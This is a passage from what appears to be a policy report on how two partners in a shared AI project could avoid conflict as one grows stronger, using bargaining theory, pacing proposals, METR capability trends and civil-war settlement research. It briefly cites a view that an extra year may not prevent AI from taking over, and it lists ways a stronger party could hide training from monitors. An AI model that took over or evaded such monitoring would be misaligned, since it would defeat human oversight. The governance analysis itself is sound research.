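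A partner also gets earlier and better warning, because it sees test results and training plans that a rival would have to infer from satellite images and spies' reports. This makes it less likely to act on a false alarm. But the shared records don't cover what B does with its own chips elsewhere. They may also show each side that the other is preparing to leave. If they do, and B can lock A out in an afternoon, both have a reason to move first, as in Powell's account of preemptive war.

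A partner's motive also differs from an outsider's, because a partner receives part of the benefits when B's AI improves, while an outsider gains nothing. States friendly enough to share an AI are less likely to see each other as mortal enemies, and most past attacks on nuclear facilities were between states that saw each other that way. But A has contributed chips and knowledge to a project that strengthens B, and would want to stop contributing even if it felt no hostility.

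One situation can follow the other. If the partnership ends and B keeps a copy, A and B become states with rival projects, and all the arguments about sabotage apply. A would know more than most rivals about where B's systems are and how they work, and B would have to plan for that. The risk of sabotage may be highest just after the split, when A still has that knowledge and B hasn't had time to change its security.

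A partnership can also alarm states outside it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, because Russia has no other way to compete. If the United States and China shared an AI, they might have less reason to fear each other but more reason to protect the AI from outsiders.

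## Slowing and spreading capability gains

A has less reason to attack or leave if B grows stronger slowly enough that it can compensate A along the way. When B's chance of prevailing rose from 0.4 to 0.8 within a year, A fought because B could give it at most one year's benefits before the shift was complete. If the same rise takes several years, B can give A up to several years' benefits.

### Two years instead of one

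The following calculation extends Powell's example, but it is an illustration and not one of Powell's results. A conflict still destroys a fifth of each year's benefits (d = 0.2), and A can still stop B's rise by fighting and winning. B gives A everything until the shift is over. After that B takes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year, which is what it could get by fighting, and A keeps 0.36. If the shift takes n years, accepting it is worth

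(1 − 0.64 × δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

to A. With δ = 0.9, this comes to 4.24 for one jump, about 4.82 for two yearly steps and about 5.80 for four. Fighting now is worth 4.8, so two steps are just enough to keep A in. B gets nothing for two years but still ends up with 5.18 in total, compared with 3.2 from a fight.

For the plan to work, the first step has to weaken A. Suppose B's odds stay at 0.4 for a year and then jump to 0.8. A would gladly wait, but a year later it would face the same choice as today and would fight, so the pause only postpones the conflict. With two steps, B's odds after the first year have to be between 0.47 and 0.72. Below 0.47, A is still strong enough to prefer fighting to accepting the second step. Above 0.72, B can insist on keeping part of the second year's benefits, and A would reject the plan at the start if it foresaw this. A gradual rise therefore works partly by taking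 away A's ability to resist.

### Why small steps often fail

Patient parties need a far slower shift. With δ = 0.99, fighting now is worth 48 to A and a two-step shift is worth only about 37. For A to accept the shift, the years in which A receives everything must make up about 19% of the value of the whole future. Two years are enough when δ is 0.9, but the shift must take at least 21 years when δ is 0.99.

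The bargain can fail even if each step would be harmless on its own. At δ = 0.99, A would accept a single rise of 0.2 in B's odds, but it would fight over two such rises in a row because it adds them up before deciding. Krainin makes the general point in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that a slow shift can cause a preventive war if it lasts long enough.

Dividing the shift into more frequent steps doesn't help unless the whole shift also takes longer. If it happens in twelve monthly steps over one year, B still has only one year of benefits to give away. A would get about 42% of the total value, compared with 48% from a fight. A joint project with monthly reviews could therefore look gradual but still move too fast for A.

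The calculation also assumes that B keeps handing over everything until the shift is complete. If B can set new terms each year and leave A only what A could then win by fighting, the shift must be spread over six equal yearly steps at δ = 0.9 and 61 at δ = 0.99.

B has to be patient too. If B's δ is only 0.6, two years without benefits followed by 0.64 a year are worth 0.58 to it, while fighting at once is worth 0.80. Chadefaux finds the same problem in bargains over things that are themselves sources of power. Fearon showed that such bargains stay peaceful, but he assumed that both sides value the future equally. If the declining side cares much more about the future than the rising side does, they may fight. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy and a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pair, but warns that nobody can observe discount factors directly. For a shared AI,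 the worst candidate for B might be a startup that needs revenue this quarter, even if it fully intended to keep to the schedule.

### Bargaining over the rise itself

B could also agree to limit how strong it becomes. In the one-year example, A accepts if B's odds stop at 0.72 instead of reaching 0.8. B then gets 5.2 in total, far more than it would get from a fight.

Chadefaux's basic model separates benefits, which the parties enjoy, from capabilities, which only affect who would win a war. The parties bargain over both, and the rising party, B, can always transfer enough capability to make its later promises credible, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. In *Negotiating Power*, Chadefaux (2009) adds that the parties still avoid war when they are uncertain how fast each side will grow.

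Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States planned a navy "second to none" and had the economy to build it, which alarmed Britain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the powers limited their fleets, and the United States agreed to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. France and Germany went further in the European Coal and Steel Community, placing two industries they would need for another war under a common authority. It could monitor production and fine members that broke the rules, although it couldn't force them to pay.

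These cases show that states do bargain over power, but not that bargaining prevented a war each time. The bargains also sometimes harmed outsiders. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, Russia, Austria and Prussia restored the balance in 1772 by taking territory from Poland.

A battleship is also much easier to give up than an engineer's skill. Chadefaux accepts that states can't hand over knowledge, training or morale, but argues that this matters less than it seems because these things make material strength more effective but rarely replace it. Luxembourg, for example, will never rival Russia, however advanced its technology. By the same argument, B could give up chips to offset what its engineers have learned. That would work only while B needed a lot of chips. If its engineers found a way to train the next model with a tenth of the computing, a concession that had seemed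 generous would be worth very little.

Chadefaux's other limits also apply to a shared AI. Some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, can't be divided into small transfers. If B gives up too much at once, it becomes the party with reason to fear the future. Many capabilities also bring benefits, so B may have to give up income to reassure A. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to calm its neighbours. A transfer that satisfies A could also leave B exposed to a third state, and B can't count on A to defend it.

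*Negotiating Power* also models when states fight to gain capabilities that will make them stronger later. In the model, they do so only if additional capabilities bring increasing returns. An AI that helps build a better AI might bring such returns, though oil fields and factories may not.

### What the partners could slow down

Several groups have proposed ways to slow AI development, usually called pacing, mostly to give people time to make AI safe or to adapt to it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when developers reach a given level of capability. A week before they wrote, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from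 a pause, which halts progress and restarts it later, and complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

None of these proposals was designed to reassure a declining partner, but A and B could adapt them.

| Measure | What A has to check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training | Every large training run and the location of B's chips | B gets the same result with less computing |
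| Capability thresholds | Results on agreed tests | B hides a stronger model, or the tests miss an important skill |
| Equal access at each stage | Which models B's engineers use internally | B has more chips on which to run the same model |
| Compute caps | What B does with all its chips, including rented ones | B labels work on stronger AI as something else |
| Compensation before each step | Whether the money or chips have arrived | B takes them back, or A keeps them and blocks the next step |

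The most detailed plan for controlling training would ban the most powerful systems. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would prohibit superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, any training run above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a joint technical body could examine the model at checkpoints and pause the run. The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. By 2025 about thirty models had already been trained with more than ten times that amount.

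Partners who wanted to continue could use the same checkpoints with a limit that rose in stages, but they would have to know where the chips were. MIRI's draft would require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, into a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research, since better methods could let someone train a dangerous model below the limit.

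A state could withdraw from MIRI's agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate with steps to ensure that it did not keep the means of building superintelligence. A state that was leaving in order to build superintelligence might well refuse, because it would want to keep its chips.

Compute caps are easier to combine with ordinary business. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing that can go toward making AI more capable. The company could use the rest for customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think the extra year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

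A cap on the share of its chips that each side can use to improve its AI would not by itself keep A from falling behind. If B has 100,000 chips and A has 20,000, a 15% cap lets B use 15,000 and A only 3,000. B can also raise its limit by buying more chips. To protect A, the cap would have to apply to the total amount of computing or allow A a larger share.

A company would show that it was within the cap by logging everything its chips did, sorting the work into categories, and publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about companies using outside computing or putting work in the wrong category, since either can happen without deliberate lying. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a 15%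 cap could actually be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed.

The partners could also delay the use of new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a rule that developers may use models for AI research only once they are a certain number of months old. They rate caps on research compute as about as good as this rule or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress at once and a lag has more effect in the long run. A lag would also give A time to study each model before B's engineers could use it to build the next one.

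Payment before each step is the easiest measure to check, at least if B pays in money or chips. It works only if A can block the next training run when B doesn't pay, and B has some assurance that A won't take the payment and block the run anyway. Smaller, more frequent payments reduce what either side could gain by cheating, but they also create more occasions for a dispute.

### Hidden progress and outsiders

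Almost any of these limits fails if B can do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that auditors must account for a company's computing even when checking a rule that doesn't limit computing, such as one that delays the use of new models. Verification built into the chips might help, but A would still have to know that the chips existed.

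B might also move ahead without breaking any rule on training, by using new models before A can. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the models Anthropic used internally from late February to late September 2026 with those it had released. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on that index at 29 points a year, so the gap equaled about nine weeks of progress. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Partners could adopt a narrower rule, under which neither side's engineers may use a model until the other side has it too.

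Outside inspectors can learn a lot that they are unable to share. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster.

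That concern is reasonable, and B would share it. The details that would best reassure A about B's progress might also help A catch up. A would probably have to accept an inspector's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, which is hard when the inspector reports no problems.

A and B also have to consider outsiders, since one that is six months behind could overtake them if they slow down for a year. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that this is why slowing down alone doesn't work. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

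Their reply is persuasive as long as the outsider depends on copying the leader. It weakens as the gap narrows and doesn't apply to an outsider with better ideas of its own. B could then say, perhaps honestly, that it must speed up to keep pace with someone else, and A would have no good way to tell whether that was the real reason.

### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

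The two-step schedule that barely kept A in the bargain took two years. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow a hundredfold in that time. If B's rise would take one year at this pace, slowing AI so that it took two would mean a doubling time of 7.2 months. That is close to the seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, so impatient partners might need to slow AI only to a pace they had already experienced. Very patient partners would need a doubling time of more than six years, which is hardly different from stopping AI progress.

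This comparison assumes that power grows in proportion to the time horizon, which nobody has shown. The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but that an error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress. If A and B agreed to stop at a 100-hour horizon, B could pass the limit months before the tests showed it.

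Forecasts are also a poor basis for a schedule. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this already looked much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That model's 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, close to the original prediction. If A and B had set dates for their steps in January, they might have abandoned the schedule in March and regretted it by November.

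### A smooth chart and an uneven shift in power

Power may shift unevenly even when a chart of AI time horizons shows a steady line. Equal distances on the chart don't even represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

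Whether B still needs A may also depend on whether the AI can complete a whole chain of tasks. Suppose a research project has twenty stages, all of which must succeed, and the AI's success rate at each stage rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%. Its chance of completing the project alone rises from about 1% to 12% and then to 82%. B would need A's engineers for most projects until the last improvement, and for about one in five after it.

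EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR could not be certain what had caused the faster progress on Anthropic's index. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic developed a larger family of models, followed by a smaller increase in speed. If progress accelerates steadily, A has time to renegotiate, but a jump may not leave enough.

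Power can also lag behind test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed. In METR's own tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

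This might reassure A somewhat, since B would still need people with good judgment. But if the missing skill turned out to be easy to train, the gap between scores and performance on real work could close quickly, and A would get little warning from the chart.

Most importantly, the chart shows how capable AI is, but the bargain depends on the difference between A and B. If both get every new model on the same day and use it equally well, AI could improve tenfold in a year without changing their odds much. Conversely, B could gain on A even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, by learning to run the current system alone.

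A and B would therefore do better to time each step by what B could do if A left. They could test this before any new training by having each side run the system for a week without the other's staff. But B would also learn from this test when it no longer needed A.

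## Outside guarantees and shared power after civil wars

Even if power shifts slowly, A may reach a step after which it can no longer defend its share. Governments and rebels face such a step whenever they try to settle a civil war, because they have to merge into one state with one army. Two countries that make peace can both keep their weapons, but rebels usually have to give theirs up while the government keeps an army.

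In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) argues that the commitment problem explains why so few civil wars end by agreement. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Seventeen of the 41 civil wars had serious negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. But only eight of the 17 led to a lasting settlement.

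The two sides could try to disarm in small, alternating steps. Walter expects this to fail because every such plan has a point beyond which one side can't defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait for that point. Even a plan that is 95% safe looks bad to people who would die in the other 5% of cases. New courts and police forces don't reassure them much either, because former enemies run them at first.

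A shared AI is most like a civil-war settlement if A moves its chips and engineers into the joint organisation. If A keeps its own staff and a working data centre, A is more like a state after an ordinary war and needs less protection.

### What outside guarantees achieved

A third-party guarantee is an outsider's promise to protect or compensate a party if the other side breaks the deal. For Walter, a guarantee is any public or implied promise by an outside power to protect the two sides while they carry out a treaty. Walter defines a settlement as successful if both sides bargained over it, the opposition survived as a group that could bargain, and the war stopped for at least five years.

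| Civil wars with negotiations, 1940–1990 | Settlement succeeded | Settlement failed |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Without one | 2 | 9 |

If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six guaranteed cases falling among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. The two successes without a guarantee, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the theory. Neither side in those wars had an organised army to disband, so neither had to be defenceless for a time.

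Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, and mediators made little difference. Long and bloody wars were more likely to lead to talks, but once talks began, only a guarantee or a military stalemate predicted success.

The result depends on a few judgement calls, however. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, but historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Walter also counts Chad's 1979 agreement as having no guarantee, although three African states had promised a peacekeeping force that didn't arrive on time. If we count Lebanon as a failure and Chad as a guaranteed settlement that failed, five of seven guaranteed settlements succeeded, against two of the ten others. If guarantees made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 19. That is still suggestive, but A would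 want to know that guarantors sometimes don't turn up.

Outsiders may also choose to guarantee deals that would have held anyway. Walter's best answer to this objection is Uganda's agreement of December 1985, which had already settled how to divide the army and the government. Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the two sides never carried out the terms.

Fearon raises a different doubt in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007). He points out that perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, some without a guarantor, and often after the two sides have learned something by fighting. In his model, the government doesn't know whether the rebels are weak or strong, and it can't commit to keeping its terms once the rebels accept. Weak rebels who accept reveal their weakness and get a worse deal later.

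Suppose weak rebels have an even chance of surviving each year of war, and δ is 0.9. To accept an offer that reveals their weakness, they would need a first payment of about 3.9 times what strong rebels get from a year of fighting. But strong rebels would take any payment larger than what they get from a year of fighting, then go back to war. The government therefore fights for a while to find out which kind it faces. Fearon shows that it could tell the two kinds apart without fighting if it could commit to its first offer, so a guarantor who held the government to that offer would help here too.

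### How reliable the guarantor must be

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much trust a guarantee needs. B's chance of prevailing will rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and fighting now is worth 4.8 to A. A permanent 55% share would be worth 5.5, but B can't credibly promise it. Suppose an outsider promises to enforce that share from next year, and A thinks the promise will hold with probability g. If it fails, A is left with a yearly amount f. A stays if

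0.55 + 9 × [0.55g + f(1 − g)] ≥ 4.8

| What A has each year if the guarantee fails (f) | How likely the guarantee must be to hold (g) |
|---|---|
| 0, because A has given up everything | 86% |
| 0.16, what A could win in a fight | 80% |
| 0.30, because A kept some chips and staff | 69% |
| 0.40, because A can run a good system alone | 48% |

These figures are illustrative, but they match a pattern Walter noticed in the treaties. Weak guarantees were enough when the terms left each side with a lot of its own strength. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie offered the southern rebels little more than a personal promise of safety. But the south also got its own government, its own tax revenue and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement, by contrast, only set up a four-member coalition cabinet, and it took about 14,000 American troops to keep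 the peace.

Walter gives three conditions for a credible guarantor. It must have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show that it means to act, such as troops already in place. It must also stay until the new government and army are working, but it doesn't have to be neutral. Groups of states find it harder to be credible because one hesitant member makes the whole promise look weak.

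### Zimbabwe, from signing to the reserved seats

The two sides in a civil war settlement can become vulnerable at different times, as in the agreement that ended the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In December 1979 the white minority government and the guerrillas of the Patriotic Front agreed in London to a ceasefire and an election in which everyone could vote. The guerrillas would be in danger first, when they gathered in camps where the Rhodesian army could attack them. White Rhodesians would be in danger afterwards, because black Zimbabweans made up 97% of the population and would control the new parliament.

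The negotiators put many of the camps near the borders with Zambia and Mozambique, so that the guerrillas could escape if the army attacked. The Patriotic Front still signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Such a small force couldn't have stopped a determined attack, but attacking the camps would have meant killing British soldiers. Robert Mugabe, one of the Front's leaders, later called the troops "the really vital element".

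White Rhodesians got a fifth of the seats in the lower house, kept control of the air force, and could hold British citizenship. Walter thinks Britain's apparent bias towards them also helped by making them more confident of surviving.

Mugabe's party won the election in early 1980, and the Commonwealth troops left. The old enemies did not go back to war, so Walter counts the settlement as a success. But from 1983, the new government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, many of whom they suspected of supporting the other wing of the Patriotic Front. Britain's guarantee had covered only the transition, so it did not protect them. In 1987 parliament abolished the seats reserved for whites.

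Each promise worked for as long as someone could use it. The troops protected the guerrillas during the few weeks when they most needed protection. Reserved seats could give white voters a voice, but a fifth of the votes wasn't enough to stop the majority from changing the constitution once its protections ran out. A second passport gave more lasting reassurance because its holders could use it without the new government's help. Mugabe had understood this distinction in 1977, when he said he would rather control the army and let the white leader, Ian Smith, have the whole of parliament than the other way round.

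### What peacekeepers add

Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) suggests that peacekeepers usually go where peace is most fragile, not to the easy cases that Walter had worried outsiders might choose. Simply comparing countries with and without peacekeepers therefore understates their effect. After adjusting for how difficult each case was, Fortna found that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

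Researchers can adjust only for the difficulties they can measure, so if the UN avoids some hopeless cases for reasons that don't appear in the data, the estimate will still be too high. But the results are fairly consistent. Walter, Howard and Fortna reviewed them in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021) and found large benefits across many datasets and methods.

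Larger peacekeeping forces seem to reduce violence while a war is still going on. Kathman and Shannon, in Mason and Mitchell's *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (2016), report that battlefield violence falls by about 70% as a UN force grows from nothing to 10,000 troops, though it doesn't usually stop altogether. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) simulated more ambitious peacekeeping from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds, compared with no peacekeeping. The simulation assumes that larger missions would have worked as well as the statistics from existing ones suggest.

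Fortna also found that small missions that both sides had accepted often did as well as larger ones with authority to fight. This counts against Walter's conclusion that unarmed observers with no military backing do little good. Fortna's finding is encouraging for a shared AI, because two great powers are much more likely to accept inspectors than a foreign army. But peacekeepers watch for fairly visible things, such as troops leaving their camps, whereas an inspector in a data centre might not notice B copying a model until it was too late.

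### Four ways of sharing power

Peacekeepers eventually leave, so the two sides also need an arrangement that can last without them. Most recent settlements include power-sharing, which guarantees each group posts, forces, territory or money. In a chapter of Mason and Mitchell's collection, Caroline Hartzell counts such terms in 34 of the 46 civil wars that ended in the 1990s, up from 6 of 13 in the 1980s. The table also shows what each type of power-sharing might mean for a shared AI.

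| Type | After a civil war | For a shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Colombia's two main parties split the seats in congress equally in 1957 | Seats on the board that sets the goal weights |
| Military | Burundi's security forces have equal numbers of Hutus and Tutsis | Mixed teams that run and retrain the system |
| Territorial | Southern Sudan got its own assembly in 1972 | Each principal hosts and runs a copy |
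| Economic | Sudan's 2005 agreement split oil revenue equally with the south | A fixed share of the income or chips |

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when the agreement included more of the four types of power-sharing. They think this is because power-sharing makes each side feel safe and gives both a reason to keep the agreement.

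One reason to include several types of power-sharing is that some will fail. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003) examines 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised to share or divide military power. *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) reports that the parties fully kept that promise in only half of them. Peace was more likely to last where they did. If each of four promises to the weaker side had an independent one-in-two chance of being kept, at least two would be kept about 69% of the time. In practice the promises aren't independent, since a government that refuses to share control of the army will probably break its promise to share oil money too.

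The direction of causation is also uncertain. Rivals who are already serious about peace may promise more and keep more of their promises. Hartzell and Hoddie would partly agree, because they see power-sharing as a costly signal: a leader who gives up the hope of total victory and risks being called a traitor is probably sincere about peace. But then peace may last largely because the rivals were already willing to make it, and A couldn't create that willingness in B by adding clauses to a contract.

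Researchers also disagree about which type works best. Jarstad and Nilsson, in *From Words to Deeds* (2008), found that peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out military and territorial terms, but found no such benefit from political ones. They argue that military and territorial terms work because the parties must give up a lot to carry them out, which shows commitment. Hartzell reports that another group found the same pattern but gave the opposite explanation, that governments give up less under these terms and are therefore more likely to carry them out.

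Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, are more sceptical and find that power-sharing rules don't prevent renewed conflict. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing formal rules with behaviour. *Power Sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace*, by Bormann and colleagues, distinguishes the rules from whether groups actually govern together. The distinction would also matter for a shared AI, because a board seat counts as power-sharing on paper even if B's engineers make all the important decisions before the board meets.

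### Guarantees that run out at the election

Many peace agreements share power only until the first election. Johnson (2020) argues in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* that this gives rebels a reason to go back to war before they disarm. The government never fully disarms, and it usually has the money and the officials to win an election. As the vote approaches, the rebels, who are the declining party in this report's terms, can see that they are likely to lose both their army and their place in government.

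In Angola in 1992, the two sides were carrying out their agreement on schedule when the first round of the presidential election went heavily in favour of the government. The rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, then returned to war. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one former rebel group won less than 5% of the vote in 2006, and some of its leaders backed a new rebellion to keep their influence in the east.

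Lasting changes to the constitution can make losing an election less dangerous. Burundi gave its Tutsi minority extra seats and required a two-thirds majority for major laws. Comoros agreed to rotate the presidency among its islands. Johnson studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015 and found that conflict was significantly more likely to end when the deal included such reforms. Temporary coalitions and merged armies didn't seem to be enough.

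In Johnson's African examples, all eight settlements with constitutional power-sharing ended the fighting between the parties for at least five years, and none of the eight with only transitional power-sharing did. The examples are less convincing than this clean division suggests. Angola's 2002 agreement counts as a success, but the country's army had killed Savimbi a few weeks earlier, so the government's victory may explain the peace better than the constitution does.

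For a shared AI, the equivalent of the election is the moment when the joint system works well enough for B to run it alone. If A's board seats, staff positions or access to chips last only through development, A will lose them just when it needs them, so it would have good reason to leave before the system was finished. Protections that began when B could run the system alone would be worth more to A than a larger share of control during development.

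### Pacts that reward the wrong people

Generous terms don't help if people who can wreck an agreement reject it. Rwanda's 1993 Arusha Accords required the Hutu majority and Tutsi minority to share power extensively. Hutu extremists opposed the deal, and the genocide followed in 1994. The agreement gave the Tutsi rebels a large role in the government and army, but that role did not protect Tutsi civilians when the killing started.

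Power-sharing can also reward violence. Sierra Leone's 1999 agreement made the rebel leader Foday Sankoh, whose soldiers were notorious for rape and mutilation, the head of a commission overseeing the country's gold and diamonds. Sankoh obstructed the peace process until UN forces arrested him the next year. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) describes how Sudan's 2005 agreement recognised only two of more than twenty-four armed groups. The others stepped up their attacks to win places in the national army.

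An AI agreement could create a similar incentive. If the United States and China gave a third country a share of their AI because it had built a dangerous model, other countries might build one too. The principals could reduce this risk by setting conditions for joining in advance that a country could not meet by building a threatening programme.

Fixed shares can outlast the conflict they were meant to settle. Hoddie gives the example of Bosnia, whose 1995 peace agreement reserved the highest offices for Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discriminatory. An agreement that named the principals of a shared AI and permanently fixed their weights could similarly shut out countries and groups that became important later. But A might reasonably object to any clause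 that made its share easier to change, since B would probably be the one to use it.

### Letting one side win

Some researchers doubt that negotiated settlements are the best way to end civil wars. When one side wins outright, it can destroy the other's army and organisation, leaving the loser unable to fight again. Monica Toft and several others have found that peace lasts longer after rebel victories. Hartzell's review lists other studies that favour government victories, negotiated settlements or neither. The studies use different lists of wars and definitions, and Hartzell points out that none of them tested whether the winners had destroyed the losers' organisations.

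According to figures that Hartzell cites, wars that end in victory also kill about twice as many people on average as wars that end in negotiation. If wars that ended in negotiation start again, they are much less deadly. These averages don't prove that negotiating earlier would have halved the deaths in any particular war, because the wars that reach a settlement may have been less deadly for other reasons.

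For two companies, letting one side win could mean that B buys A's share of the project. A might be happy with the price, and the commitment problem would end because B would have no promises left to keep. For two states, it could mean that B gains sole control of a very powerful AI, the outcome A wanted to prevent. Toft's finding is about how long peace lasts and gives little evidence of how well the losers live under it.

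### Who could guarantee a shared AI

When two companies strike a bargain, the government of the country where they operate could guarantee it. That government can already enforce a contract, seize a data centre or block a merger. Its guarantee is weaker if it wants one of the companies to win, or if it depends on that company's AI for defence.

The United States and China have no such authority above them. No third country could defeat either in a war, so a guarantor would need a narrower form of leverage. A country that hosted the main data centre could cut its power. Suppliers of advanced chips or chipmaking machines could stop selling to whichever side broke the agreement. A group of countries could hold money that the cheating side would lose, though Walter's warning about hesitant coalitions would apply. An AI might also act as guarantor, if the principals could trust it more than they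 trust each other.

Each candidate guarantor has to meet Walter's conditions both on the day of signing and after B has grown stronger. A host country's threat to cut off electricity works only while B has no copy of the AI running elsewhere. A chip supplier loses most of its leverage once B can make good chips itself. The guarantor's interests may also change, because B could offer it access to the AI in return for ignoring violations. If B's system becomes good enough to run the guarantor's hospitals or defend its networks, punishing B may hurt the guarantor more than it hurts B.

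Haile Selassie's promise to the southern Sudanese shows how quickly a guarantor can disappear. Army officers overthrew him in 1974, two years after the agreement. The peace lasted until 1983, when Sudan's president dissolved the southern government and a second civil war began. The agreement counts as a success under Walter's five-year test, and eleven years of peace were worth a great deal to the southerners, but the stronger side eventually took back what it had promised.

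A guarantor can also be too strong. The Syrian troops who enforced Lebanon's 1976 agreement didn't leave until 2005. If A and B gave a third country physical control over their AI to protect them both, that country might use the AI for its own purposes. Giving the guarantor the power to stop the AI, but not to run or copy it, would be safer.

How long the guarantor has to remain effective depends on what A will have afterwards. In the same example, suppose A trusts the guarantor completely for a fixed number of years and knows that B will then set the terms. If A would be left with only 0.16 a year, the guarantee must last 17 years for A to prefer the deal to a fight. That is a very long time in AI, and few outsiders could be sure of keeping up with B for that long. If A could use the guaranteed period to build enough chips and staff to get 0.40 a year on its own, eight years would be enough.

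A therefore needs posts and assets that it can use without B's permission. The Patriotic Front's camps near the border and the southern officers in Sudan's army were examples. For a shared AI, they might include a data centre on A's territory, a current copy of the model, and engineers who regularly help train the next one. A vice-chairmanship with no staff would add very little. B will worry that these assets also make it easier for A to leave, but without them A has to rely almost entirely on an outsider that B may soon be able to ignore.

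## Technical ways to bind the stronger party

A human guarantor must stay willing and strong enough to act after B has grown more powerful. Technical measures could do part of that job by ensuring that B either can't break its promise or would lose a lot by doing so. Patell and Guest examine these measures in the hardest case, where the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and wants its rivals to believe that it won't threaten their survival. In this report's terms, the United States is B and a worried rival is A, though Patell and Guest reverse the letters in their own models. Partners in a shared AI would usually fear something milder, such as losing their share of control, but many of the same tools would apply.

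### Promises that cost too little to break

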